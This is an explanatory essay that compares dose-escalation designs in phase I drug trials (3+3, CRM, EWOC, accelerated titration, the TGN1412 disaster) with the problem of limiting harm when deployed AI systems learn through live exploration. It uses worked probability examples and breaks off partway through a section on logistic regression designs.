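# Dose-Escalation Trial Designs as a Way to Limit Harm from AI Systems That Learn in Use

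## Learning by trying things on people

A phase I trial is the first test of a new drug in people. For most illnesses the participants are healthy volunteers, but in cancer research they are patients. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials* (Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere, 2019) attributes this to how harmful the drugs can be and to the interest in whether they help people with the disease. A dose-escalation design is a set of rules for deciding how much of the drug each patient gets, including where to start, how far to step up and when to stop. Investigators want to find a dose worth giving to later patients without poisoning too many of the current ones. They can't spread patients evenly over all the doses, because patients on the highest doses would suffer badly and patients on the lowest would get too little of the drug for it to do anything.

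Developers of AI systems that keep learning after release face a version of the same problem. They can rule out some dangers in advance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely read research agenda, gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. A little prior knowledge is enough to choose the book. But according to the paper, some exploration in the real world will probably always be necessary, since no simulator captures every complex situation. Dangers that developers can't identify beforehand have to be discovered in use.

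Suppose a bank runs an assistant that answers customers' questions. When a customer asks how to postpone a loan payment, the assistant has always passed the question to a member of staff. The bank now lets it answer directly for one customer in twenty and records how each case turns out. This is called exploration, which means trying an option whose effects are uncertain in order to learn about it. If the direct answers go well, the assistant gives more of them. Changing a system's behaviour using data from its own live use is called online learning. Some of the direct answers will be wrong, and a few customers will miss a payment and owe a penalty. The bank can define that outcome beforehand as a harm event, but it can't learn how often it happens without exposing some customers to the risk. Cursor already uses online learning to train its coding assistant, Composer, and produces a new checkpoint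 (a saved version of the model) every five hours.

### One trial, from first cohort to recommended dose

Shulman, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *A Phase 1 Trial of Fimepinostat in Children and Adolescents*, report a trial small enough to follow patient by patient. Fimepinostat, taken as a capsule, blocks two kinds of enzyme involved in several childhood cancers. Adults had taken it, but nobody had data on its side effects in children. The investigators started at 27.5 milligrams per square metre of body surface, 78% of the equivalent adult dose, and planned to increase it to 35 and then 45, or reduce it to 18.75 if necessary. They followed the 3+3 rule, under which investigators treat patients in groups of three, called cohorts, and look at the side effects before choosing the next dose.

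Before any child took the drug, the investigators had to decide which side effects would count against a dose. These are called dose-limiting toxicities, or DLTs. Doctors grade side effects from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). In this trial, a grade 4 fall in platelets counted as a DLT, however brief. So did most grade 3 reactions outside the blood, though nausea that settled within 72 hours did not. Even a grade 2 reaction counted if it lasted a week. Only side effects in the first 28 days counted, and the investigators excluded from the count any patient who had no DLT but took less than three quarters of the planned dose. Fifteen patients entered this part of the trial, and twelve remained in the count.

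None of the three patients at 27.5 had a DLT, nor did any of the three at 35. At 45, one of six did. The investigators declared 45 the recommended dose and began giving it to further patients with particular tumours in the next part of the trial. The first three all had a DLT. This triggered a safety rule in the design, and the investigators cut the recommended dose to 35. By the end, one of the five patients who could be counted at 35 had had a DLT. No patient died of the treatment, and no patient's tumour shrank enough to count as a response.

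Over both parts of the trial, four of nine patients at 45 had a DLT. If that is the true rate, a group of six will still show one DLT or none about 17% of the time, so the result in the first six patients was not very unlikely. A small trial can pass a bad dose even when everyone follows the rules. This trial caught the bad dose because it had a rule for counting DLTs after the search for a dose was supposedly over.

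### Targets, overdoses and two ways of stating doubt

The target toxicity rate, θ, is the share of patients that investigators accept will have a DLT at the chosen dose. Aziz and colleagues put the usual range at 0.20 to 0.35. A θ of 0.25 means the investigators accept a serious side effect in one patient in four.

The maximum tolerated dose, or MTD, is derived from θ and has two common definitions. Suppose four doses have true DLT rates of 5%, 15%, 28% and 45%, and the target is 25%. Aziz and colleagues define the MTD as the dose with the rate closest to the target, which here is the 28% dose. Other trials define it as the highest dose whose rate stays within a limit, so if the limit is 25%, the MTD is the 15% dose. In *Safety, Pharmacokinetics, and Pharmacodynamics Evaluation of Ivonescimab*, the MTD is the highest dose at which fewer than 33% of patients have a DLT in the first 28 days.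 An overdose is any treatment above the MTD, whether or not it harms the patient. The 45% dose is therefore an overdose under both definitions, and the 28% dose is an overdose only under the second.

Nobody running a trial knows the true rates, but they can express their uncertainty as a posterior probability, which is how likely a statement is given a starting assumption and the results so far. Aziz and colleagues describe the simplest case, which starts by treating every DLT rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After S DLTs in N patients, the posterior distribution for the rate is Beta(S + 1, N − S + 1). For fimepinostat at 45, one DLT in six patients gives a 33% posterior probability that the true rate is above 30%, and four in nine gives 85%.

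The other way is to use a confidence bound. Shulman and colleagues give the DLT rate at 35 as 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 72%, so the upper bound is 72%. The method that produces such intervals captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. If a very cautious designer admitted a dose only when its upper bound was below 30%, no dose in the fimepinostat trial would have qualified, and a new dose would need eleven patients in a row without a DLT. Small trials can't reach that level of certainty, so their designers have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

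### Bandits, and where they came from

Computer scientists usually study trial and error with a model called the bandit, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In the version described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), an algorithm picks one of K options, or arms, in each of T rounds and sees only that arm's result. The algorithm has to explore, because if it always picked the first arm, it would never find out whether the second was better.

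The usual score is regret, the total shortfall against always choosing the best permitted option:

R(T) = μ\*·T − (μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T))

Here μ\* is the average reward of the best arm, and μ(a_t) is the average reward of the arm chosen in round t. If the bank's assistant solves 80% of cases by answering directly and 70% by passing them to staff, and it passes on 400 of 1,000 customers, its regret is 40 solved cases. If the bank forbids direct answers for safety, passing customers to staff becomes the best permitted option and the regret is zero. Regret also doesn't measure harm unless the reward includes it, so an algorithm can have very low regret and still incur many penalties.

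*Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (Berry, 2025) uses a small example to show why exploring is useful. Two treatments with unknown success rates are available for four patients. The first treatment works for the first patient and fails for the second, so its estimated success rate is one half, the same as that of the untried treatment. The third patient should still get the untried treatment, because the result may help the fourth. Choosing this way raises the expected success rate from 50% to 55.6% with four patients, and to about 65% with a hundred. An experiment on the present person is worth more when more people come later, and a popular AI system has a great many later users.

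The bandit model began in medicine. In 1933 William Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, proposed letting early results steer the treatment of later patients, and saw "no objection to the use of data, however meagre, as a guide". *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) reports that Herbert Robbins posed the problem again in 1952, apparently unaware of Thompson, and that the name "two-armed bandit" first appeared in 1956. Thompson's problem was how to compare treatments, which is now done in late-stage trials, so the bandit model is related to dose escalation but did not come from it. Trialists were slower to adopt the model than advertisers and news sites. *Revisiting the multi-armed bandit model for the optimal design of clinical trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2013) found that bandit designs were much studied but rarely used in trials, largely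 because they can make a trial worse at detecting a real difference between treatments.

The AI safety literature approached the subject through the harm that exploration can cause. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed safe exploration among its problems and noted that it was arguably already the most studied of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines it as minimising the undesirable behaviour or harm that arises from an algorithm's learning process. Its cases are accidents with self-driving cars, which it attributes mainly to people neglecting the safety measures they had, a problem no exploration algorithm would have fixed.

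### Four quantities a procedure can limit

A designer who wants exploration to be "safe" still has to say what to limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven common ways of writing a safety limit for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. For a comparison with trials, four quantities matter most:

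- The chance of harm to the next person. This limit applies afresh at every step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) has a related example from medicine, a maximum dose at each administration.
- The number of people given an unsafe option. This counts exposures and ignores whether anyone came to harm. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, call a dose unsafe when its true DLT rate is above θ, and study the expected number of patients who receive one.
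- The expected number of harm events. This is the average total if the whole process could run many times over. Limits on expected totals are among the most popular in reinforcement learning, partly because they have the same mathematical form as the reward.
- The probability that total harm passes a ceiling. A harm budget, which is a ceiling on total harm fixed in advance, needs a limit of this kind if it is to hold in nearly every run and not only on average. Shen and colleagues build their own algorithm around a close relative: the average toxicity over the trial must stay at or below θ with high probability.

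A procedure can satisfy one of these and fail another. Suppose the bank explores on 100 customers and sets four limits. No customer may face more than a 10% chance of a harm event. No customer may get an option whose true harm rate is above 10%. The expected number of harm events may not exceed five. The chance of more than five harm events may not exceed 10%.

If each of 100 customers faces an independent 5% risk of harm, the procedure stays within the limit for each person, gives nobody an unsafe option and has an expected total of five harm events. However, the chance of more than five is 38%. If instead one customer faces a 50% risk and the other 99 face a 1% risk each, the expected total falls to about 1.5 and the chance of more than five falls to 0.2%. This comfortably meets both limits on the total, but exposes one customer to five times the permitted risk.

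A third arrangement is closer to how software works. The bank sends one update to all 100 customers at once, with a 95% chance that it harms none of them and a 5% chance that it harms them all. Each person's risk is 5% and the expected total is five, as when the risks were independent. The chance of passing the ceiling is only 5%, well within the limit. But the limit doesn't restrict how far the total can exceed the ceiling, and if the update is harmful, the total reaches 100. With independent risks, more than twenty harm events would occur in fewer than one in a million runs.

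Some of these limits imply others. Wachi and colleagues give an inequality by which the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of times the system is in one, so a designer can limit the probability by limiting the expected number. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a similar proof for robots, with the warning that the implication holds in only one direction. This approach also requires a strict limit on the expected number. To guarantee at most a 10% chance of six or more harm events without knowing how the risks depend on one another, the bank would have to keep the expected total at 0.6. If it knew the risks were independent, it could allow a little over three.

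These distinctions matter fairly little in a trial of twelve patients, because a limit on each patient's risk also keeps the total small. With a 30% limit, the expected number of DLTs is at most 3.6. But if a deployed system exposes each of a million customers to a one-in-a-thousand risk, the expected number of harm events is a thousand, even though every customer's risk is within the limit.

### What might correspond to what

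Jacko has a table of the terms different fields use for the same parts of a bandit problem. A patient in biostatistics is a time step in reinforcement learning, a treatment is an action, and a design is an algorithm. A similar table for dose escalation and online learning is easy to write. Its right-hand column lists the assumptions behind each match.

| Dose-escalation trial | Deployed system that learns | What has to be true |
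|---|---|---|
| Patient | Interaction | The harm from one interaction falls on one person and doesn't spread |
| Dose | Exposure level: the setting that developers raise in steps, such as share of users, autonomy or size of change | A higher level is at least as risky as a lower one |
| DLT | Harm event | Someone notices the harm and records it before the next decision |

Each row is a hypothesis to be tested. The same mathematics can describe a patient and an interaction, but a rule that protects patients may not work for interactions. The middle row already looks doubtful. A larger dose raises the risk to the patient who takes it, but expanding the bank's experiment from one customer in twenty to one in ten doubles the number of people exposed without changing the risk of each direct answer.

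## The first dose and the size of each step

Someone has to choose the first level, whether it is milligrams of a drug or the share of a bank's customers, before seeing what any level does to people. Drug developers usually start with a reduced version of a dose tested in animals, and for cancer drugs the reduction is fairly modest. According to pharmaphorum's *From preclinical toxicology to clinical safety*, a trade-press guide, teams testing a small-molecule drug often start at about a tenth of the dose that severely poisoned one animal in ten. If 60 milligrams per square metre severely poisoned one rat in ten, the first patient would get 6. For biologics, which are drugs such as antibodies made from living cells, teams start at about a sixth of the highest dose that caused no severe toxicity. A lower starting dose would protect the first patient better, but it might be too weak to treat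 the cancer. Where people have already taken the drug, investigators can start much higher, as they did in the fimepinostat trial.

Another method ignores toxicity and looks for the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect, called the "minimal anticipated biological effect level" or MABEL. It isn't the default in oncology, but pharmaphorum lists it as mandatory for drugs that could set off an extreme reaction such as a cytokine storm, in which immune cells flood the body with inflammatory signals. The TGN1412 trial shows why these drugs are an exception.

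### TGN1412

TGN1412 was an antibody that activates T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to a receptor called CD28. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped to use it to treat autoimmune diseases and a cancer of the immune system. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that monkeys tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram a week for four weeks, so the company took that dose as the level with no adverse effects. The first human dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of that level.

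The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) records that six healthy volunteers received the drug and two received a placebo at a private research unit in London on 13 March 2006. The first infusion of the drug began at 8 a.m. and the sixth at 9 a.m. Symptoms appeared one to two hours after the infusions, and by midnight all six men given the drug needed intensive care. According to Attarwala, the first man was already reacting when the sixth infusion began.

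The 500-fold margin was calculated from the highest dose the company had tried on the monkeys, which had shown no signs of illness at any dose. *Living in LALA land*, a history of antibody engineering, reports that scientists later pointed to differences between monkeys and humans in how their cells express CD28. If an animal can't have the reaction, its no-effect dose can't be used to predict the reaction in humans, and dividing that dose by 500 doesn't create a safety margin. The monkeys' cytokine levels had risen moderately, which was a faint warning. The company had also mentioned cytokine release in its advice to the ethics committee, but rated the risk as low.

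The starting dose explains why the first man fell ill, but five more did because of the dosing schedule. The Royal Statistical Society's working party argued that investigators should leave a "proper interval" between volunteers, long enough for problems to emerge before the next person gets the drug. It saw no compelling reason to treat volunteers together apart from speed, cost, convenience and less variable blood measurements. One alternative it suggested was to treat people in pairs, one on the drug and one on placebo, so that six pairs would need only five intervals. The interval also has to be long enough for test results to come back. In this trial the blood samples went to an outside laboratory, so doctors didn't have the cytokine readings when they needed them.

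Practice did change. *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (Day, 2006) reports that a British government panel under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, made 22 recommendations. For riskier drugs, the panel wanted one person to receive the first dose and a wait before anyone else received it, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. The Royal Statistical Society asked for every protocol to justify its starting dose, its interval and its dose steps. TeGenero's protocol had planned doses of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5, so the first step would have been fivefold. It also stated that the planned total of 32 volunteers was "not based on a formal statistical assessment". The European regulator's later advice, summarised in EMA's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017), covers when to stop a study and what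 must happen before it moves to the next dose.

Treating one person first would have worked well here because the reaction was fast and affected everyone. But this approach is poor at detecting less common harms. If a dose harms one person in ten, the first person has a 90% chance of being unharmed. Investigators have to treat several people at the same dose and count how many are harmed.

### The 3+3 rule and its arithmetic

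The 3+3 rule is the standard way of doing this in cancer trials. Li, Zhou and Yan (2024), in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, describe the usual version, which runs as follows:

1. Treat three patients at the current dose.
2. If none has a DLT, move up one dose and start again.
3. If exactly one has a DLT, treat three more patients at the same dose. Move up if none of the new patients has one.
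4. If two or more patients at a dose have a DLT, that dose is too high. Stop escalating and go back down one dose.
5. Bring the number of patients at the lower dose up to six. If no more than one of them has a DLT, declare that dose the MTD. Otherwise go down again.

Suppose every patient at some dose has the same probability p of a DLT, independently of the others. The trial can move past that dose in two ways. Either the first three patients all avoid a DLT, which has probability (1 − p)³, or exactly one of them has a DLT and the next three all avoid one. The probability of exactly one DLT in three patients is 3p(1 − p)², because any of the three could be the unlucky one. Multiplying by (1 − p)³ for the next three patients gives 3p(1 − p)⁵. So:

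P(move up) = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

| True DLT probability | No DLT in the first three | One DLT, then none in the next three | Chance of moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.729 | 0.177 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.343 | 0.151 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.047 | 0.17 |

The bottom row shows why people consider the rule cautious. A trial goes past a dose that harms half the patients who receive it only about one time in six, and it reaches such a dose only after passing all the lower ones.

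The same arithmetic shows that the rule is inaccurate. At a DLT rate of 30%, which is within the usual range of targets, a trial has about an even chance of moving to a higher dose. A trial has a 91% chance of passing a dose with a 10% DLT rate, but only a 61% chance of passing five such doses in a row. Starting very low and taking many small steps therefore gives the trial more chances to stop too early.

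In the earlier example, the four doses have true DLT rates of 5%, 15%, 28% and 45%, and the target is 25%. Working through all the paths shows that the 3+3 rule selects the 28% dose, the closest to the target, only about three times in ten. About six times in ten it selects a lower dose or none. The rule doesn't use the target, so investigators who would accept DLTs in 20% of patients follow the same steps as those who would accept 33%.

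### Why trials still use it

*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, a practical guide, reports an "overwhelming consensus" among statisticians that the 3+3 rule is sub-optimal. Even so, Li and colleagues found that 74% of the phase I cancer trials they reviewed from 2020 to 2022 used it. An earlier review had found 88%.

More recent protocols suggest a faster decline. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of company-sponsored protocols from 2021 to 2024. The 3+3 rule appeared in 40% of them and BOIN in 32%. BOIN is a newer design whose decision rules investigators can work out before the trial starts. A co-author's summary of the same review, in OncoDaily's *Impact of FDA Project Optimus Guidance on Design of Early-Phase Clinical Trials*, reports that the share of Bayesian designs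 rose from 48% to 75%. Part of the gap between 74% and 40% is probably due to delay, since investigators write a protocol before enrolling the first patient and often publish results years later. The restriction to company trials may matter less, because Li and colleagues found no significant difference in design between company and academic trials.

The rule's great advantage is that a doctor can apply it without a computer and anyone can check the decision afterwards. Li and colleagues list obstacles to the alternatives, including a lack of time, statisticians and money, and note that many practitioners see statistical models as black boxes. Riviere and colleagues add that software is lacking and that safety boards are unfamiliar with the methods. They also point out that the evidence for the newer designs comes mostly from simulations, which may not persuade a clinical team.

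The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has both rejected and accepted alternatives to 3+3. Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues describe in *FDA and Innovative Designs* how the agency turned down a model-based design in 2012 and required a variant of 3+3. In 2021 the FDA formally accepted BOIN as fit for finding an MTD, and BOIN became more widely used afterwards. Riviere and colleagues don't credit this growth to the FDA alone, since BOIN also had easy-to-use software.

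Li and colleagues think the 3+3 rule has "functioned well in the real world". They also report that 48% of dose-escalation trials never reached an MTD, but this is weak evidence for or against the designs. When the 3+3 rule stops too early, it usually declares an MTD that is too low, and such a trial would count as having reached one. A trial that runs out of doses without finding an MTD may have tested a drug with few serious side effects in that range.

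### Cohorts, skipped levels and faster starts

The size of a cohort is the number of people who take a risk before anyone learns from the result. Small cohorts limit the damage from a bad dose but make the trial slow. With the fimepinostat trial's 28-day window, treating twelve patients one at a time would take eleven months, while treating them in four cohorts of three would take under four months. Waiting is also bad for patients with advanced cancer, so most trials compromise on cohorts of about three.

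Designers also limit how far one cohort's results can move the dose. *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* (Lee and Ji, 2025) proposes a design that eventually fits the dose to how each patient's body handles the drug. Its more conventional first stage begins at the lowest dose, treats patients in cohorts, and uses a statistical model to recommend the next dose. If the recommended dose is two or more levels higher, the no-skip rule lets the next cohort go up only one level, because early recommendations rest on very few patients. If three patients have no dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), the true DLT rate could still be as high as 63%, using a one-sided 95% bound.

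Lee and Ji also have a speed-up rule. If no patient has had a DLT so far, the next cohort moves up one level, even if the model recommends staying at the same dose. Together, the two rules make the trial climb exactly one level per cohort until the first DLT. After that, the model has more influence on the dose, but it still can't raise it by more than one level at a time.

A rule against skipping dose levels gives less protection when the levels are far apart. Lee and Ji's simulated trials use doses of 15, 30, 60, 90 and 120, so the first two steps double the dose and the last adds a third. The fimepinostat investigators planned increases of less than 30%. TeGenero's fivefold increase would have satisfied the rule, since 0.5 was the next dose on its list.

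Accelerated titration starts faster by using cohorts of one. In the version that Rogatko and colleagues describe as the FDA's recommendation, each patient gets double the previous patient's dose until someone has a moderate side effect or a DLT. Two more patients then receive that dose, and the trial continues under 3+3 with steps of 50%. This can greatly reduce the number of patients who get too low a dose. If the right dose is a hundred times the starting dose, doubling with one patient per level puts seven patients on doses below the right one, while steps of 50% with three patients per level put 36 patients on such doses.

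Rogatko and colleagues simulated several versions of this design on a scale of doses from 0 to 1, with a target DLT rate of 33%. Most were safe in most scenarios. But when the true MTD was 0.1 and the trial also started at 0.1, the average share of patients with a DLT came close to 50%, even though the first simulated patient always had a harmless outcome. Doubling is a bad idea if the first dose is already the highest acceptable one. Rogatko helped develop the rival design that did best, so the comparison isn't neutral, but that doesn't change the danger of doubling from the limit.

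### Algorithms that assume a safe start

Many safe-exploration algorithms assume that the first dose is safe, whereas in a trial its safety is an informed guess. Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, study how to find the best of several drugs without giving anyone a dose whose expected harm exceeds a fixed limit. They assume that one dose of each drug is already known to be within the limit. They also assume that harm rises with the dose and, in their more general setting, that it rises no faster than a known rate.

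A bound on the slope makes it possible to say something about doses that nobody has tried. If the harm at the current dose is at most u, the limit is γ, and harm can rise by at most L for each extra unit of dose, then the largest step that is certain to be safe is:

step = (γ − u) / L

Suppose the limit is 0.30, the measured harm at a dose of 1 is 0.10 with a margin of error of 0.05, and L is 1. Then u is 0.15, and the next dose can be at most 1.15. If the designer assumes that harm is exactly proportional to dose, the next dose can be 2, because twice 0.15 is 0.30. The data are the same in both cases, so the larger step depends on the stronger assumption about how the drug works and may be unsafe if that assumption is wrong.

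Wang and colleagues prove that, in the proportional case, their algorithm stays within the limit throughout with high probability. Nobody could prove this for 3+3, which assumes nothing about slopes or even about the first dose. But with five drugs, yes-or-no outcomes and a 5% allowance for failure, the algorithm's formula requires about 1,200 patients per drug in the round that brings the margin of error on measured harm down to 0.06. No phase I trial could enroll that many patients, though a popular AI system might have that many interactions in minutes.

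An AI developer would get a known safe action mainly from past use. The bank has passed questions about postponing payments to its staff for years, and it can look up how often those customers ended up with a penalty. Simulated tests before release are more like animal data and can mislead in the same way. Records of past use can also mislead once conditions change. If a new loan product brings ten times as many questions and staff take a week to reply, customers may miss payments while they wait.

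Limits outside the model can bound harm. If the bank's payment software rejects any refund above 50 euros, no single mistaken refund can cost more than that, whatever the model has learned. But this cap doesn't supply Wang and colleagues' slope. For that, the bank would need to know how much worse outcomes could get when it gives the assistant slightly more freedom, and it has no general law from which to work that out.

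### When the safe start is unsafe

Trials sometimes start too high. In 2.3% of the dose-escalation trials that Li and colleagues reviewed, the MTD turned out to be below the lowest dose. *A Phase I Trial of Low-Dose Gemcitabine Combined with ATR Inhibitor Elimusertib*, for example, describes a trial that opened under 3+3 and had so much toxicity in the first cohort that the investigators rewrote the protocol. They cut the total amount of elimusertib in each cycle to a third, reduced gemcitabine by 30%, and switched to a Bayesian design. The high starting doses had already harmed patients in the first cohort, but the investigators were free to go lower. Lee and Ji's design ends the trial if even the lowest dose fails its safety check.

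Wang and colleagues' algorithm for the proportional case never sets the next dose below the starting dose, even if the measurements indicate that only half as much would be safe. This is harmless if the starting dose is safe, as the proof assumes. If it isn't, the algorithm keeps giving people an unsafe dose for as long as the drug remains a candidate, and each round needs more than four times as many patients as the one before. A developer borrowing the method would have to add a rule for going below the starting dose or for stopping.

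The number of people exposed before the first check matters just as much. Suppose 100,000 customers a day ask the bank about postponing a payment, and the bank lets its assistant answer one in twenty directly. The bank expects almost no harm, but the true rate of harm is 4%. A check after one day would come too late for about 200 customers. If the bank had started with 50 customers and then waited, an average of two would be harmed, and the bank would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one case. It would have to wait until those customers' payments fell due, because the damage from a wrong answer about a deadline isn't visible before then.

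## Choosing the next dose from the results so far

The 3+3 rule has no target rate and doesn't use the results from people treated at doses other than the current one. Since 1990 statisticians have proposed many replacements that start from a target and use more of the results. The three families that matter most here differ mainly in how much they assume about how harm rises with dose. The continual reassessment method assumes a curve. Escalation with overdose control adds a limit on the chance of an overdose. Interval designs assume no curve and compare the DLT rate at the current dose with two fixed boundaries.

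### The continual reassessment method

O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method (CRM) in *Continual reassessment method* (1990). They argued that investigators in a phase I trial need to find one dose with the target DLT rate, and that the exact shape of the curve linking dose to toxicity is of little interest. In their view, investigators should keep treating patients at whichever dose currently seems closest to the target rate.

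Before the trial, the investigators guess the DLT rate at each dose. Statisticians call this list of guesses the skeleton. Suppose there are four doses, the guesses are 10%, 20%, 30% and 45%, and the target is 30%. The method then shifts the whole list up or down with a single unknown number, a:

DLT rate at dose i = (guess for dose i)^a

If a is 1, the guesses are right. If a is ½, the drug is more toxic than expected, and the 20% guess becomes 45%. If a is 2, the drug is less toxic than expected, and the 20% guess becomes 4%. A real trial allows a continuous range of values and does the calculations by computer, but three values are enough to show how it works.

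Say all three values are equally likely at the start. Three patients take dose 2 and none has a DLT. The probability of that result is (1 − p)³, which is 0.17 on the toxic curve, 0.51 on the expected curve and 0.88 on the mild one. Dividing each probability by the sum of the three gives the curves new weights of 10.8%, 32.7% and 56.5%. The estimated DLT risk at each dose is the weighted average of the three curves, and the next cohort gets the dose whose estimate is closest to 30%.

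| DLTs in three patients at dose 2 | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Next dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 14% | 21% | 33% | 4 |
| 1 | 19% | 29% | 39% | 52% | 2 |
| 2 | 26% | 39% | 49% | 62% | 1 |

Results from three patients at dose 2 have changed the estimate for dose 4, which nobody has taken. This is how CRM learns from few patients, but it also leads to the alarming result in the top row, where the method would jump from dose 2 to dose 4 after three good results. Most trialists would add a no-skip rule like the one in Lee and Ji's design, so the next cohort would get dose 3.

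The starting weights matter too. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) describes a version of CRM that omits them. It can't produce an estimate until at least one patient has had a DLT, so the trial often has to begin under a simpler up-and-down rule.

CRM has a decent record in real trials. Iasonas and the method's inventor, O'Quigley, reviewed 53 CRM trials published between 2003 and 2013. According to Cytel's *Bayesian Trial Designs are Safe, Efficient & Flexible*, they found an average DLT rate of 18%, with 74% of patients treated at or near the MTD. The 18% includes patients on the low early doses, so the rate at the recommended doses may have been higher. "At or near the MTD" has to mean the MTD that each trial estimated, because nobody knows the true one.

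CRM fails mainly when the guesses in its skeleton have the wrong shape. Because one number has to fit every dose, results at low doses can then outweigh a clear warning at a high one. This happened in a real trial described later.

### Escalation with overdose control

CRM as described above treats a dose five percentage points over the target as no worse than one five points under it. Most doctors would disagree. Escalation with overdose control, or EWOC, builds their view into the rule. It takes the same inputs as CRM plus one more number, α, which is the accepted probability that the next patient's dose is above the MTD. The computer works out a posterior distribution for the MTD itself, and the next patient gets the dose x for which

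P(MTD < x | data) = α

Trialists often set α at 0.25. In the four-dose example, the MTD (here the dose whose DLT risk is closest to 30%) is dose 1 on the toxic curve, dose 3 on the expected curve and dose 4 on the mild one. After three patients without a DLT, the probability that the MTD is below dose 3 is 10.8%, and the probability that it is below dose 4 is 43.5%. With only four doses available, EWOC picks the highest one with at most a 25% probability of exceeding the MTD, which is dose 3, whereas CRM picks dose 4. If one of the three patients has a DLT, CRM stays at dose 2, but EWOC goes down to dose 1 because the probability that the MTD is dose 1 is 45%.

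Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, show that the rule is equivalent to minimising an expected loss that depends on which side of the MTD the dose falls:

- if x is below the MTD, the loss is α × (MTD − x)
- if x is above the MTD, the loss is (1 − α) × (x − MTD)

Suppose α is 0.25 and the dose, x, is raised by one milligram. If the MTD is higher than x, the patient is a milligram less underdosed, which lowers the loss by 0.25. If the MTD is lower, the patient is a milligram more overdosed, which raises the loss by 0.75. Raising the dose is worthwhile as long as 0.25 × P(MTD > x) is more than 0.75 × P(MTD < x), and the two are equal when P(MTD < x) is 0.25. So α = 0.25 treats a milligram too much as three times as bad as a milligram too little. With α = 0.10 it is nine times as bad, and with α = 0.50 the two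 errors are equally bad.

This is a useful way to set a safety parameter because doctors can argue about whether three is the right ratio. The bank could similarly argue about how many customers would have to get a quicker answer from its assistant to make up for one who misses a payment.

EWOC limits overdoses, which only indirectly limits the number of people harmed. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues, 2015) describes its defining property as treating an expected share α of patients above the MTD. In a trial of 30 patients with α at 0.25, that is seven or eight people. This figure is an average over the MTDs possible under the starting assumptions, so if the drug is much more toxic than assumed, a larger share will get too much.

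### EWOC in a real trial

Tighiouart and Rogatko describe a 1999 trial in which investigators at Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia used EWOC to test R115777, a drug that blocks an enzyme some cancers depend on. The investigators were looking for the dose at which one patient in three would have a DLT. Doses could range from 60 to 600 milligrams per square metre, and the investigators began by treating every MTD in that range as equally likely. They started α at 0.3 and raised it in small steps to 0.5.

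After 33 patients, more than many phase I trials enrol, the recommended dose for the next one was 328. The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) was still very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 160.5 to 536.1, a more than threefold range. Because α had reached 0.5, the probability under the model that 328 was an overdose was one half.

The argument for raising α is that early doses could be far above the MTD, while later ones are likely to be only a little above it. But raising α can cause the dose to increase right after a patient has a DLT. Suppose the MTD is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 60 milligrams and α is 0.25, so the next patient gets 30. That patient has a DLT, and the range moves down to between 18 and 56. If the schedule raises α to 0.35 at the same time, the next dose rises to 31.3 milligrams.

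A design is coherent if it never raises the dose immediately after a patient has a DLT and never lowers it immediately after a patient has none. Tighiouart and Rogatko prove that EWOC with a fixed α is coherent. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, point out that some versions with a varying α are not, and propose making α depend on the toxicities seen so far.

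A fixed α has a different problem. *Improving Safety of the Continual Reassessment Method via a Modified Allocation Rule* (2018) reports that EWOC leads to few DLTs on average but underestimates the MTD in many realistic situations. A rule that always picks a dose from the low end of the likely range will tend to end up at a low dose if α never increases. The starting range can make this worse. If the investigators assume the MTD can't be above 600 but it is really 800, escalation slows as the dose gets close to 600 and the trial never reaches the right dose.

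EWOC can also fail because patients differ. Naptumomab estafenatox is an antibody-based cancer drug, and some patients already carry antibodies that may neutralise it, so they may tolerate higher doses. Tighiouart and Rogatko found that ignoring this difference when choosing doses would give many patients severe side effects and leave many others on doses that were too low. In simulations with two groups that had different MTDs, a design that treated them as one group overdosed more patients. Adjusting for a difference that didn't exist made the design only slightly worse.

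### Logistic regression designs

CRM's single number moves the whole curve at once, so the data can't make it steeper at the top while leaving the bottom alone. A Bayesian logistic regression model, or BLRM, has two numbers:

log(p / (1 − p)) = c + b × log(x / x_ref)

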